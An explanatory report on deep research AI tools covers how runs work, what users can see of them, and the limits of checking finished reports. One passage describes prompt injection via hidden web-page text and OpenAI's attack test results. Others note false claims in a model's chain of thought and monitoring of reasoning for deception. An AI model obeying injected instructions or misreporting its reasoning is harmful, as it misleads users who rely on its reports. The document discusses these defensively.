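# Deep research tools as the first mass-market unattended AI agents

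## What deep research tools are and how a run works

Deep research tools are AI products that take one question, search and read the web for about two to 45 minutes, and return a long report with citations. Google released the first product under that name, Gemini Deep Research, in December 2024. OpenAI added deep research to ChatGPT in February 2025, and by mid-April Perplexity, xAI and Anthropic all offered similar tools. The companies market them for work often given to junior analysts, such as assessing a competitor or researching a company's background, and for smaller jobs like choosing a car.

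A user can ask a deep research tool a question, leave, and come back to a finished report. Any trust the user then places in the report is usually based on the report alone. Final-output review means checking the report and its citations without looking at how the tool produced them. Whether that is good enough depends a good deal on what happens between the question and the report.

### Agents, chatbots and unattended runs

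People in this field use the word "agent" loosely. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), an engineering post by the company behind the Claude models, defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". A language model is a system that produces text one fragment at a time. A tool is anything the surrounding software lets the model operate, such as a search engine, a browser or a programming environment. The model writes a request (a tool call), the software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model uses that result to write its next request. The loop continues until the model writes a final answer or hits a limit. No programmer fixes the order of the steps beforehand.

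A search-augmented chatbot uses the same parts for a much shorter job. It makes one or a few searches and answers from the results. If the first results are poor, the chatbot has to work with them, while the agent can search again. OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT* recommends search for quick facts and deep research for questions that require reading and comparing many sources. In *How Deep Research Works*, Sridhar and Selvan (2025), an engineer and the product manager for Google's tool, say Google built it because chatbots tended to answer hard questions with a plan for finding the answer, which the user then had to carry out.

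The line between a long chatbot answer and a short research run is not always clear. The Decoder's *Grok 3 adds deeper search and AI image editing capabilities* describes xAI's DeepSearch answering a question about AI news in about a minute from 40 sources, which could count as either.

In an unattended run, the user doesn't need to watch or approve anything between starting the run and reading the report. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) told users that a run would take 5 to 30 minutes, that they could "step away or work on other tasks", and that they would be notified when it finished. Users of Google's tool can "quite literally turn off your computer", according to Google's *Gemini Deep Research*, because the run takes place on Google's servers. A run makes many calls to models and outside services over several minutes, and some of them fail, so Google's system keeps a shared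 record of the task's state and resumes from it after a failure.

Users can still control a run. Google has shown them a plan to approve from the start, and OpenAI's users can now approve a plan too, as well as interrupt a run. In Google's launch post, *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini*, Citron (2024) described the tool as working "under your supervision", and the supervision he described was revising or approving the plan. After that, the run goes ahead in the same way whether or not anyone watches.

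### Launches and access

Google opened Gemini Deep Research on 11 December 2024 to Gemini Advanced subscribers, who paid about $20 a month, according to Selvan. At first it worked only in English and only on the web. On 13 March 2025, Google let people without a subscription use it for free "a few times a month", in more than 45 languages (Citron, 2025, *New Gemini app features, available to try at no cost*).

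OpenAI first released its deep research tool to subscribers on the $200-a-month Pro plan on 2 February 2025, with up to 100 queries a month. All users of the cheaper Plus plan got it on 25 February. On 24 April OpenAI extended it to free users, with five queries a month, and raised the allowance to 25 for Plus and 250 for Pro. OpenAI could afford the larger allowances because it added a lighter version that ran on a smaller model, o4-mini. Queries switched to this version automatically once a user had used up their allowance for the full version.

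Perplexity, a search company, offered free access before either of them. Its Deep Research appeared on 14 February 2025 with five free queries a day and 500 for subscribers, as Engadget's *Perplexity has its own 'Deep Research' tool now too* (2025) reported. In the launch text, which Gilbane (2025) reprinted, Perplexity promised dozens of searches and hundreds of sources in two to four minutes. xAI followed with Grok 3 on 17 February, according to UNU's *Deep research revolutionizing information synthesis with AI*, and BGR reported that the subscription that included it cost $40 a month. Anthropic released its Research feature on 15 April as a beta for its Max, Team and Enterprise plans in the United States, Japan and Brazil (*Claude takes research to new places*, 2025). Subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan got it on 3 June.

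In his software weblog post *Introducing Perplexity Deep Research*, Willison (2025) judged that the Google, OpenAI and Perplexity products "all do effectively the same thing". That is fair from the user's side, but the products differ more internally.

### One question from start to finish

Sridhar and Selvan's team at Google regularly used a test question that asked what it takes to get an athletic scholarship for shot put and how to get one. A chatbot advised talking to coaches, finding out how far one should be able to throw, and keeping one's grades up, but the person asking wanted the specific grades and distances.

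Gemini first turns such a question into a research plan and shows it to the user, who can edit it. Once the user presses start, the model determines which parts of the plan it can pursue at the same time and which must wait for earlier results. For instance, it can search for grade requirements and throwing distances at the same time, but it needs both before it can list the colleges within the applicant's reach.

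The tool then runs searches and opens some of the links they return. Web pages vary in how easily a machine can read them. Sridhar showed two sites about music festivals in Portugal, one with most of the information in a single view and one whose layout made the same information harder to reach. A page can also be on the right subject without answering the question. His example was a search for the best roller coaster for children that returns a list of the top ten roller coasters with no mention of children, so the system has to detect the omission and keep searching. Some answers require more than one page. To work out what a scuba certificate costs, the tool needs the structure of the course from one source and a dive centre's prices from another. When two sources seem to mention the same organisation, it also has to check whether they do.

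Partway through the shot-put run, the tool has found the qualifying standards for Division I, the top tier of American college sport, but nothing yet for Divisions II and III. So the model revises the plan and searches again for the two missing divisions. The tool uses extra time and computing so that it can choose each next action based on what is still missing.

An understandable mistake can also creep in here. Division III colleges offer no athletic scholarships, a fact that appears in the written version of the talk but not in the talk itself, where Sridhar speaks of finding "the equivalent" for the other divisions. An agent looking for an answer for each of the three divisions could give participation standards for Division III instead of reporting that it has no scholarships, and the report would still look complete.

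Text accumulates during a run, but a language model can take in only a limited amount at once, measured in tokens (fragments of a few letters each). Google uses a model that accepts a million tokens. Its system keeps the current task in detail and moves older tasks from the same conversation into research notes that the model can look up. Anthropic's system cuts off text beyond 200,000 tokens, so the lead agent saves its plan to a separate memory near the start.

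According to Google, the search stops when the model determines that it has enough information. Computing capacity also limits how long a run can last. Selvan joked that the first version had to finish within five minutes because "beyond that, we don't have the chips". The user has no part in the decision to stop, and a reader of the report would have trouble telling whether the last search found nothing new or the time ran out.

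The model then writes the report. Google says Gemini identifies themes and inconsistencies in what it gathered and critiques its draft in several passes. In Anthropic's design, the system then gives the report and the collected documents to a separate citation agent, which finds where citations belong. Anthropic writes that this "ensures all claims are properly attributed to their sources". There is some reason for caution about that, because the system writes each sentence before adding its citation. In principle, a claim that the model got from one page, or from no page, can end up with a link to another page that fits or nearly fits. OpenAI describes no separate citation stage and lists citing specific sentences or passages among the research model's abilities.

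Very little of the text that a run generates reaches the user. Willison (2025) calculated the cost of one call to a deep research model through a developer interface. The model made 48 searches and produced 95,305 tokens of reasoning and 498 tokens of answer, for 53 cents. That answer was unusually short, but one twenty times as long, with the same reasoning, would still have been only about a tenth of what the model wrote. The run record is the complete log of searches, opened pages, notes, drafts and reasoning, and final-output review examines none of it.

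Google promised that its tool would save "hours" of work. According to a footnote in the launch post, the company based this on comparing the time a person would need to read everything the tool browses with the time the tool takes to produce a report. The comparison leaves out the time a person needs to check the report.

### One model or several agents

OpenAI launched its tool as a single model, a version of its o3 reasoning model optimised for browsing and data analysis. The company trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rewards the attempts that succeed, and training makes similar attempts more likely. The tasks were hard problems that required browsing and reasoning, and the model could use a browser and a programming tool. OpenAI says this training taught the model to plan a long series of steps and to backtrack when a line of search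 fails.

OpenAI's published results are consistent with the idea that longer searches improve performance. On its internal set of expert-level tasks, the model's pass rate rose when OpenAI allowed it more tool calls. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of more than 3,000 expert questions, the model scored 26.6%, against 9.1% for o1, an earlier reasoning model without browsing. On GAIA, a test of practical questions that need web browsing and other tools, it scored 67.4% on a single attempt, a few points above the previous best. OpenAI found the GAIA answers "widely leaked online" and had to block several sites so the model couldn't look them up. Both tests grade short answers, though, and a model that is good at finding one hard fact may still write a poor ten-page report.

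In Anthropic's Research, an orchestrator agent reads the question, chooses a strategy and creates subagents, each with its own objective, tools and context window. Usually three to five subagents search in parallel. Each one searches, judges what it finds, refines its next query and returns a summary. The orchestrator combines these results, decides whether it needs another round, and eventually writes the report. Anthropic's instructions include rules of thumb for effort: one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, and more than ten subagents for complex research.

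Anthropic reports that this arrangement beat a single agent by 90.2% on its internal research test. In one example, asked to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 index, the single agent failed with slow searches one after another, while the group succeeded by dividing up the companies. Anthropic says its system does best on questions that split into independent parts. It also says that multi-agent systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens". An ordinary agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and the multi-agent system uses about fifteen times as many as a chat. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. A fair part of the 90.2% may therefore come from using nearly four times as many tokens, and a comparison with a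 single agent allowed the same number would have been more informative.

Adding agents creates new problems. Early versions created 50 subagents for simple queries. When subagents were given a brief instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one studied the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Subagents could not coordinate with one another, and the orchestrator could not redirect them while they worked. The orchestrator also starts from what the subagents send back rather than from the pages themselves, so if a subagent misreads a page or omits a finding, the agent that writes the report may not know.

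When users complained that its agents were "not finding obvious information", Anthropic also could not tell from the finished output whether the fault lay in the queries, the choice of sources or a broken tool, so it added full tracing of runs.

Google's tool falls between the two designs. Its planner shares its state with separate task models, and Google trained its models for multi-step planning much as OpenAI did. OpenAI's description dates from February 2025 and covers the o3 version. The company has since changed the underlying model, so the contrast may be less sharp now than at launch.

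### Were these the first mass-market unattended agents?

Google claims to have "pioneered the Deep Research product category", and the dates support this. It is harder to establish that deep research tools were the first AI agents that many ordinary people used and left to work alone, and there are three other candidates.

AutoGPT is the oldest. The developer Toran Bruce Richards published it as free, open-source code in March 2023. It used OpenAI's GPT-4 to split a goal into steps and work through them in a loop, including by searching the web. By that summer well over 100,000 people had starred the project on the code-sharing site GitHub, but a star is only a bookmark. Running the program required using a command line, having an account with OpenAI's developer service and paying for every call. By default it asked the user to approve each command, but a continuous mode removed the approvals,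 and some hobbyists used it to run AutoGPT unattended. AutoGPT reached a large audience of enthusiasts, but not a mass market.

Devin, a coding agent that the start-up Cognition showed in March 2024, comes closer to running unattended. An engineer could give it a task in a chat message, leave it to work on its own cloud machine and review the code afterwards. Cognition made it generally available to engineering teams for $500 a month in December 2024, the same week Google launched Deep Research.

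OpenAI's Operator, released on 23 January 2025, operated a web browser by clicking and typing, and could order groceries or book a table. It was available at first only in the United States, to the same $200-a-month subscribers who got deep research ten days later. Unlike deep research, it needed its user close by. It handed control back for passwords and payment details, asked for confirmation before placing an order or sending an email, and required the user to keep watching on some sensitive sites.

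Gemini Deep Research has a better claim than these three to being the first mass-market unattended agent. In December 2024 it cost about $20 a month, came inside a consumer app, needed no technical skill, and ran by itself after one click of approval. "Mass-market" is a stretch for a paid, English-only feature in its first weeks. The term became reasonable sometime between 14 February 2025, when Perplexity released its version for free, and 24 April, when free users of ChatGPT got access to ChatGPT's version.

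Usage figures would settle whether deep research tools were the first mass-market unattended AI agents, but neither Google's two announcements nor OpenAI's, which the company was still updating in February 2026, includes a count of users or runs. Citron wrote of "incredible enthusiasm", and Selvan recalled that the team had not been sure anyone would wait five minutes for an answer and was "really positively surprised". OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion people a week, but that covers all uses of ChatGPT, and the monthly allowances show only how much people may use deep research. The evidence for the claim is therefore fairly strong on price, access and the lack of supervision, but the number of users can only be inferred.

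### The products in late 2026, and the step to acting

By late November 2026, deep research was a standard menu option. OpenAI's help page describes a run that begins with a proposed plan and ends in a report with an activity history, which summarizes how the research went. The page no longer lists allowances in a single table. Limits vary by plan, a counter shows how many tasks are left, and fixed monthly allowances reset 30 days after first use. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists three Pro plans, at $100, $200 and $500 a month, all with deep research.

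It is now less clear which model OpenAI's deep research tool uses. The Decoder's *Google launches Deep Research and Deep Research Max agents* reported in April 2026 that the tool had moved to GPT-5.2 after an update in February. OpenAI now says only that deep research uses "the latest models" by default, and that users can pick an older one. Exame's *ChatGPT fica melhor em ler fotos e comparar preços com GPT-6.2 Sol* (2026) reported on 23 November that ordinary ChatGPT conversations were moving to GPT-6.2 Sol, but did not mention deep research. Google's product page names Gemini 3 and says its tool can search the user's Gmail, Drive and Chat as well as the web.

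Not all runs have grown longer. Google still says it produces reports "in minutes". Its separate Deep Search feature in the search engine took about five minutes as of May 2026, according to Google's *Use Deep Search in AI Mode for in-depth research*. Anthropic allows the longest runs for consumers. Most of its reports take five to 15 minutes and the hardest take up to 45, according to Anthropic's *Claude can now connect to your world*. Google also offers developers Deep Research Max, which it suggests running overnight to have a due diligence report ready by morning.

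The tools have remained read-only. OpenAI's version can look things up in a user's connected apps, but it "does not use app write actions as part of research". A bad run produces a bad document, which does no harm until somebody relies on it.

In its February 2025 launch post, OpenAI wrote that combining deep research, which investigates, with Operator, which "can take real-world action", would let ChatGPT carry out increasingly sophisticated tasks. On 17 July 2025 it made a version of deep research with a visual browser available inside ChatGPT agent, a mode of ChatGPT that works through tasks for the user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* record that by 25 August 2026 its ChatGPT Work product could complete tasks on some websites where the user had signed in, and OpenAI again suggested that users hand off a task and "step away". On 29 September, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*,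 OpenAI introduced "dots", always-on agents with their own cloud computers that keep working on a goal between conversations. The user defines what a dot may do on its own. In October, Google announced comparable agents, each with its own Gmail account, as Hale (2026) reported in *Google reveals Gemini Agents*.

The old routine of starting a task, leaving and reviewing the result works less well for these products, because a user can decide not to rely on a report but can't stop an email that an agent has already sent. This is presumably why OpenAI lets users limit what a dot does on its own, and why some actions in ChatGPT Work pause until the user approves them.

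## What a user can see of a run

Google and OpenAI both show users some information about a run before, during and after it, and both have added to these displays since launch. A user who looks at them reviews more than the final output. How much more depends on whether the displays let someone work out how the tool arrived at a particular claim, which varies a good deal between parts of a run.

### Before the run

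Gemini Deep Research has shown users a research plan since its launch on 11 December 2024. Sridhar and Selvan demonstrated it with a venture capitalist's request for the latest breakthroughs in small nuclear reactors and for interesting companies in the supply chain. Gemini replied with a card titled "Small Nuclear Reactor Advancements" that set out the planned research and had buttons to edit the plan or start the research. Selvan compared this to a good analyst, who would explain the approach before getting to work. In Cottrill Research's *Assessing Gemini Deep Research With 2.5 Pro*, a professional researcher valued the plan because it confirmed, before the run began, that Gemini had understood the topic.

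At launch, OpenAI's tool asked the user to clarify the task before it started work, according to *Agents Go Deep*, an article about the launch. Users can learn from a clarifying question what their request left open, but not what the tool is going to do. On 10 February 2026 OpenAI added a plan that users can edit. Rocky (2026), in *ChatGPT Significantly Upgrades Deep Research*, reported that a bulleted list of topics had replaced the questions, though OpenAI's current help page says ChatGPT may still ask them.

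Google tells users to click "Start research" to approve the plan, so the run waits for them. ChatGPT's start button has a countdown, and the run begins by itself after 60 seconds if the user changes nothing, as the journalist Barry Collins reported in TechFinitive's *ChatGPT Deep Research just got a lot more useful for businesses*. A ChatGPT user who turns to something else for a minute may therefore return to a run based on a plan they never read.

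Even a user who reads the plan learns only which topics the run is supposed to cover. The published examples don't include a rule for choosing between sources that disagree. The agent can also revise the plan during the run, as Gemini did in the shot-put example.

Users have firmer control over sources. Since February 2026, they have been able to give ChatGPT a list of websites. Research stays within those sites unless users turn on full-web search, in which case the listed sites get more weight than the rest of the web. OpenAI doesn't explain how much more. Google lets users choose between kinds of source. As of January 2026, according to Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps*, they could add Gmail, Drive, uploaded files or notebooks from NotebookLM, Google's tool for working with one's own documents, and could switch off Google Search.

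If a user limits a run to a strict list of sites, anyone who later reads the report knows that every web page behind it should come from that list. Neowin's *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-5.2 and real-time controls* attributes some of the inaccuracy of earlier reports to unreliable pages from the open web. A list would keep those out, but it would also exclude any good source the user didn't think of, so the feature is most useful to people who already know the field.

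### During the run

The first version of Gemini Deep Research showed the websites it was browsing, with a running count, and users could open and read the pages while they waited. Selvan said some users pushed the count into the thousands to see how high it would go. Users can learn little from the count about the quality of the pages or what the model took from them, though a high count may look like thoroughness.

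Google later added a "thinking panel" that shows users what the model has found so far and its planned next steps. By about April 2025, Cottrill Research could see Gemini's key search terms, how it gathered resources and how it determined the scope of the question. Its review describes a similar "thinking out loud" feature in OpenAI's tool and Grok.

OpenAI's tool had a sidebar from the start, which OpenAI described in February 2025 as "a summary of the steps taken and sources used". As an example, OpenAI published part of a run on a question from GAIA, a test of practical web questions. The task was to find which compound a 2012 article in the journal *Scientific Reports* had studied. The excerpt has 21 short notes, each with a heading such as "Clarifying the search" or "Navigating search filters", interspersed with 19 labels that mark a search or the opening of a page.

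A reader can follow the general direction of that run. The notes show the tool identifying a set of conference papers, looking for the conference they came from, and later broadening its search, but the labels omit its search terms and the addresses of the pages it opened. One note mentions articles about carbon nanoparticles in food caramels without explaining where that idea came from, and the other published notes don't return to it. In two places the tool seems to have had trouble getting into a website, but the notes don't make clear which page it failed to read. A few sentences carry no information, such as "This approach feels methodical and precise." OpenAI withheld the end of the run to protect the benchmark's answer, and it may have removed the search terms for the same reason, so the actual sidebar may have shown more.

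For the first year, users of ChatGPT's tool could only watch a run, and Neowin reported that a common complaint was that they couldn't change a request once the run had begun. Since February 2026, they have been able to interrupt a run, add instructions and change which sources it may use. Rocky found that ChatGPT ticked off topics as it completed them. OpenAI's *Deep research* (2025, updated May 2026), a guide for workplace users, advises people to watch the live progress and the running plan, and to step in when they want to narrow the scope.

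That advice fits poorly with these products' main selling point, which is that the user can leave while the tool works. Interrupting a run helps a user who is watching when the tool takes a wrong turn, but one who comes back 20 minutes later depends on whatever record the product has kept.

### After the run

Both products give the user a report with links to its sources. Selvan said that Gemini's designers try to show "all the sources we read as well as all the sources we used". A user can compare the two lists to find pages that the agent opened but left out of the report. The citations carry over when a user exports the report to Google Docs.

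Cottrill Research's review shows the limits of a source list. Asked for tariff-monitoring tools launched between 23 February and 23 April 2025, Gemini produced a report with 74 cited sources. Each entry gave the date Gemini accessed the page, but the publication date appeared only if it was part of the web address. A reader needs the publication date to check sources against a two-month window, and the reviewer warned that someone glancing at the list could mistake the access date for it.

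Some links in a Gemini answer may also lead to pages the model didn't rely on. Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, which covers the Gemini app as a whole, describes the links as content "related to parts of Gemini's response", and a page can be related to a sentence without being its source.

ChatGPT's finished reports have opened in a full-screen view since February 2026. MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Deep Research Mode Gets a Fullscreen Document Viewer* describes a table of contents on the left and an expandable list of citations on the right. The view also has an activity history that shows how the research progressed. OpenAI removed the older version of the tool on 26 March 2026 but kept its past results available.

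| Tool | Before the run | During the run | After the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | Editable plan (December 2024); choice of source types (by January 2026) | Live list of websites (by early 2025); thinking panel (by about April 2025) | Report with source links (December 2024); lists of pages read and pages used (by early 2025) |
| ChatGPT deep research | Clarifying questions (February 2025); editable plan and choice of websites (February 2026) | Sidebar of steps and sources (February 2025); live progress and interruption (February 2026) | Report with citations and a summary of the model's thinking (February 2025); full-screen view with sources and activity history (February 2026) |
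| Grok DeepSearch | Unconfirmed | Visible "thinking out loud" (by about April 2025) | Report with sources (February 2025) |

These records last only as long as the user's settings allow. When a user deletes a ChatGPT conversation, the deep research results are deleted with it, subject to the plan's retention policy. Gemini users can find past reports only if they have left the Keep Activity setting on. Reports also often reach people who never see the conversation that produced them. ChatGPT users can download a report as a Word, PDF or Markdown file, and OpenAI doesn't say whether the file includes the activity history. A colleague who receives it may have only the text and its citations to check.

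### One decision in an activity history

Collins's review gives a good example of what an activity history can add. He asked ChatGPT to compare different age groups' use of social media sites, then edited the plan to focus on people aged 35 to 50, the market for a hypothetical product. The tool recorded in its activity log that "different sources use varying age bands" and that it would use the closest ones available. It would take ages 35 to 54 from Ofcom, the British communications regulator; 35 to 44 and 45 to 54 from DataReportal, which publishes statistics on internet use; and 30 to 49 and 50 to 64 from Pew, an American research centre.

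This choice could affect how well a survey group matches Collins's market, which covers the 16 single years of age from 35 to 50. If every year of age had about the same number of people, 80% of Ofcom's group would belong to that market, because its 20-year band includes all 16 years. Only about 46% of the people in Pew's two bands would belong to it, because the bands cover 35 years and the older one, 50 to 64, overlaps with the market by a single year. Using Pew's 30-to-49 band alone would have raised the share to 75% and left out only the market's 50-year-olds.

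So a reader of the log can find a questionable decision and propose a better one. Someone who followed the citation to Pew would find real figures, and would have to notice that the ages were wrong for the question. But the lines that Collins quotes don't show how the tool combined the two Pew age bands, or whether it looked for a source with a closer match. They contain the tool's plan, which a reader would still have to compare with the report.

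The final report also mentioned the mismatch, so a careful reader could have found it without opening the log. Collins was understandably reassured that the tool had highlighted the problem. The log would have mattered much more if the report had left out the mismatch, and one journalist's demonstration can't show how often reports omit such problems.

### What the products leave out

The displays omit or only summarize several parts of a run. The evidence is best for Gemini and ChatGPT. For Grok, it covers only visible reasoning, which isn't enough to settle any of the points below.

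Neither company describes a list of the search results that the agent saw but did not open. Gemini's two lists cover pages it read and pages it used, and ChatGPT's covers "sources used", so a result the agent skipped because of its title would appear in none of them. A user would have to repeat the search to find it, and might get different results. Information the agent never searched for is even harder to find, and Willison (2025), in *Deep research System Card*, singled out the resulting omissions as the errors that a user can't easily spot.

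Gemini shows pages that the agent read but did not cite. OpenAI describes ChatGPT's source list as a section for checking references, and doesn't specify whether it includes pages that the agent opened but didn't use. If it leaves them out, a user can't tell whether the agent missed an important page or read it and ignored it.

Pages that the agent could not open are harder to trace in either product. Cottrill Research found that Gemini and its competitors don't go behind paywalls and use whatever is free, such as press releases or the public description of a market research report. When one of these tools cites an expensive report, it may therefore have used only the page that advertises it. The reviewer also said it is unclear which sites these tools can access, since publishers can block automated readers.

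The companies also don't describe any way to see the text of a page as the agent received it. A user who follows a link sees the page as it is now, laid out for a person. The agent may have read an earlier version, only part of the page, or text that a human visitor wouldn't notice. Such text can include instructions aimed at the model, an attack known as prompt injection, and one likely purpose is to change what the tool recommends.

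OpenAI tested for this before launch and published the results in its safety report, the *Deep Research System Card* (2025). It tried five kinds of text attack, including one meant to make the tool recommend a particular website, with about 200 attempts at each. Before OpenAI added its defences, between 1.5% and 4% of the attempts succeeded. Afterwards, none succeeded for four of the kinds and 0.5% did for the fifth. Attacks that also used images succeeded more often before the defences, up to 18.5% of the time. Their success rate then fell to zero for four kinds and 2.6% for the fifth, although these tests used fewer than 40 attempts each. OpenAI expects some real attacks to be more advanced than its tests, and a user whose report had been steered in this way could compare it only with the visible page.

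Users see the agent's reasons for preferring one source to another only when those reasons happen to appear in the notes, as the age bands did. Neither Google nor OpenAI promises to explain each choice, and a run that reads dozens of pages involves many. OpenAI's workplace guide suggests prompts that ask the tool to point out where evidence is weak or conflicting, and to separate evidence from hypotheses. Such prompts may well bring more of these judgments into the report, but the tool still selects which ones to mention.

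Gemini keeps material that it gathered but did not use, so a user can ask a follow-up question about a point that the report skipped. The reply will be newly generated text rather than the original note. In October 2026, OpenAI began letting users of GPT-6 Pro, a ChatGPT model that can divide work among several agents, open each completed task and see what that agent had done. OpenAI announced this for ordinary chats and didn't mention deep research, but something similar would help with research runs that use several agents.

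### Reasoning summaries and OpenAI's system card

The raw reasoning is the largest part of a run that users don't see. Models of this kind write a chain of thought, a long working text, before each action and before the final answer. According to the system card, ChatGPT showed users a summary of this text, written by a second model, a version of o3-mini with its own instructions. IBM's *OpenAI's deep research aims to outthink analysts* was therefore not quite accurate in crediting OpenAI's tool with "showing its work through a visible chain of thought".

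A summary written by a language model can drop a doubt, play down a dead end, or describe a step as more deliberate than it was. The system card reports results for the summariser on OpenAI's standard tests for disallowed content and safety. These tests check whether the summaries contain harmful material. OpenAI reports no test of whether the summaries match the reasoning they summarise.

The underlying reasoning can also be wrong. Testers OpenAI hired to probe the model for weaknesses noticed cases in which its chain of thought contained false claims about its tools and abilities. An accurate summary would repeat such a claim, so a misleading line in the activity history might come from the summariser or from the model itself, and the user cannot tell which.

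At launch, a commenter on the LessWrong discussion *OpenAI releases deep research agent* argued against trusting even a fresh copy of the same model to report what an agent is "thinking". That seems too strong for everyday use. A summary that mentions a specific page, figure or age band, as in Collins's example, gives the user something definite to check. Users have little reason to rely on vaguer statements, such as that the tool compared several sources or confirmed a finding.

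Some of the concern comes from how OpenAI trained the model. According to the system card, another model graded responses during training against known answers or, for open-ended tasks, against a list of criteria. As described, this is a kind of final-output review, so a model that reached a good answer by poor methods could still score well. OpenAI mentions no reward for keeping an accurate or readable record of how the model reached its answer.

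The card also reports a test of social stereotypes, on which the model picked the right answer 95% of the time when a question had a clear one, but only 63% of the time when the right answer was "unknown". OpenAI writes that the model was significantly less likely than GPT-4o, an earlier ChatGPT model, to answer that it didn't know. The questions were nothing like research tasks, so this is weak evidence about reports, but it suggests there may be grounds for doubt even when an activity history shows none.

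The system card came out on 25 February 2025, just over three weeks after Pro subscribers got the tool. The LessWrong discussion includes a complaint from launch week that a product built on o3 had been released without one. OpenAI says in the card that it tested the model's safety before launch and tested further before widening access. It rated the model medium risk overall, and this was the first model it rated medium risk for cybersecurity.

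The card also discusses monitoring for misuse. It lists detection of people who seek help with weapons, cyberattacks or influence operations, and of people who use the tool to gather private information about others. It doesn't mention anyone at OpenAI checking runs for misread sources.

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that it was monitoring the model's hidden reasoning in real use for signs of deception and harmful intent, according to AEI's *Reading the Mind of the Machine* (2025), which calls this the first such disclosure by a leading AI company. In September 2026, OpenAI announced additional monitoring for GPT-6 Astra that looks for cases where an agent may have misinterpreted the user's instructions, and that can pause a conversation so the user can review it. This is closer to what a reader of research reports would want,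 but OpenAI doesn't specify whether it covers deep research runs. It also looks for departures from the user's instructions, and a run can follow those instructions while misreading its sources.

Google says that Deep Research "shows its thoughts", but doesn't say on its product page whether users see the model's own text or a summary. Google's developer interface offers "thought summaries", which suggests that the app shows summaries too.

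### What developers and administrators get

Developers who build on these tools can see more than consumers can. OpenAI opened its deep research models to developers in June 2025. Its API lists the steps of a run, including the search terms the agent used and the addresses of the pages it opened. The published GAIA example leaves out these details. The API also returns the final text with the position of each citation. It doesn't return the text of the web pages or the raw reasoning, but developers can request a summary of the reasoning. Willison paid for the reasoning tokens his query used and could see how many there were, but he couldn't read the reasoning itself.

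Google released its research agent to developers on 11 December 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Google's *Build with Gemini Deep Research* presents it as a way to build the agent into other applications. Developers can receive thought summaries during a run, so they can see about as much of the agent's reasoning as a consumer who watches the thinking panel.

Organisations that give ChatGPT to their staff can also get information about a run through OpenAI's compliance interface, which lets administrators retrieve workspace activity. OpenAI says this includes details of deep research activity and the conversation in which the task began, so an employer can match a run to the person and the request behind it. OpenAI's help page leaves the log's fields to separate technical documentation, so it does not show whether the log also includes each search and each opened page.

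Administrators also control who may use deep research and which company apps it can read. These controls serve security and record-keeping well. But checking a claim requires seeing the passage the agent read and why it chose that passage, and OpenAI doesn't promise administrators either.

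## What checking a finished report can and cannot catch

Someone who receives a deep research report as a Word file can still check much of it by opening the links, reading the pages, comparing the report with what they know about the subject, and searching the web again. These checks catch different errors, and some take far more time or knowledge than others.

### Errors sorted by how a reader can find them

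Suppose a town councillor asks a deep research tool whether the town should replace its diesel buses with electric ones. The tool recommends the switch in a long report with 41 citations. This hypothetical report contains one example of each kind of error.

The report puts the price of a depot charger at £60,000 and cites an address on the transport ministry's website. The councillor clicks on it and gets an error message. The link may be stale, meaning that the page once existed but is now unreachable, or fabricated, meaning that there is no sign the page ever existed. To tell which, she has to look up the address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) uses the same test, counting a dead link as fabricated if the archive holds no copy from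 any date. The archive is incomplete, so the test will sometimes label a stale link as fabricated.

A claim can be true even if the link cited for it is fabricated. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment research, includes a report that cited a non-existent page for Synopsys's $35 billion acquisition of Ansys. Other sources confirmed the acquisition and the price.

The bus report also claims that a neighbouring city's electric buses cut running costs by 30%. The link opens the city's transport review, which gives 30% as the target and 11% as the saving so far. This is an unsupported citation, in which the page is real but doesn't back the claim. The councillor can find the error only by reading to the right passage. *Deep FinResearch Bench* gives a real example. An AI-written report stated that the British competition regulator closed its investigation of Amazon's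 marketplace in February 2024, and cited the regulator's page on the case. The timetable on that page gives the closure date as 3 November.

A hurried reader could accept the Amazon citation, because the link works and leads to the right case at the right regulator. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tests citations in three increasingly difficult steps: whether the link works, whether the page is on the claim's topic, and whether it supports the specific facts. The Amazon citation would pass the first two.

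The report then gives the life of a bus battery as 15 years and cites a manufacturer's brochure with the same figure. The brochure is a weak source, meaning it contains the claim but is a poor authority for it. Following the link shows only that the figures match. To catch the problem, the councillor has to know or suspect that a manufacturer's figure may be optimistic and that independent tests might give a lower one.

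Readers can easily miss weak sources, even in a report chosen to advertise the tool. In *The Deep Research problem*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans examined a sample report about smartphones on OpenAI's product page. Its figures came from Statcounter, which measures web traffic and so over-represents iPhones, and Statista, which republishes other people's data. A reader from outside the industry would probably not have noticed either problem. Evans also checked whether the sources contained the figures, which he treats as a separate question from whether the figures were right, and found a figure that the citations didn't support. The report gave the iPhone's operating system, iOS, 69% of the Japanese market, but Statcounter had not shown 69% for over a year, and the research firm behind Statista's data gave 36%.

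The bus report omits an audit from a third city, which found that its electric buses lost a third of their range in winter. All 41 citations could be correct and the recommendation still wrong. To find an omission, the councillor has to search again or read the run record. The record would help if the agent had opened the audit and then ignored it. If the agent never found the audit, the record would contain only the searches that missed it, and she would need to notice that none of them mentioned winter. According to the University of Sydney (2025), journalists who tried OpenAI's tool found that it could miss key details and struggled with recent information.

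Reports also contain claims with no citation, which a reader who checks only the links will miss. According to *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for research reports, existing automatic citation checkers typically test only sentences with an explicit citation. A sentence without one may rely on a source cited two paragraphs earlier or on no source at all, and the reader has to work out which before checking it.

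### The arithmetic of spot checks

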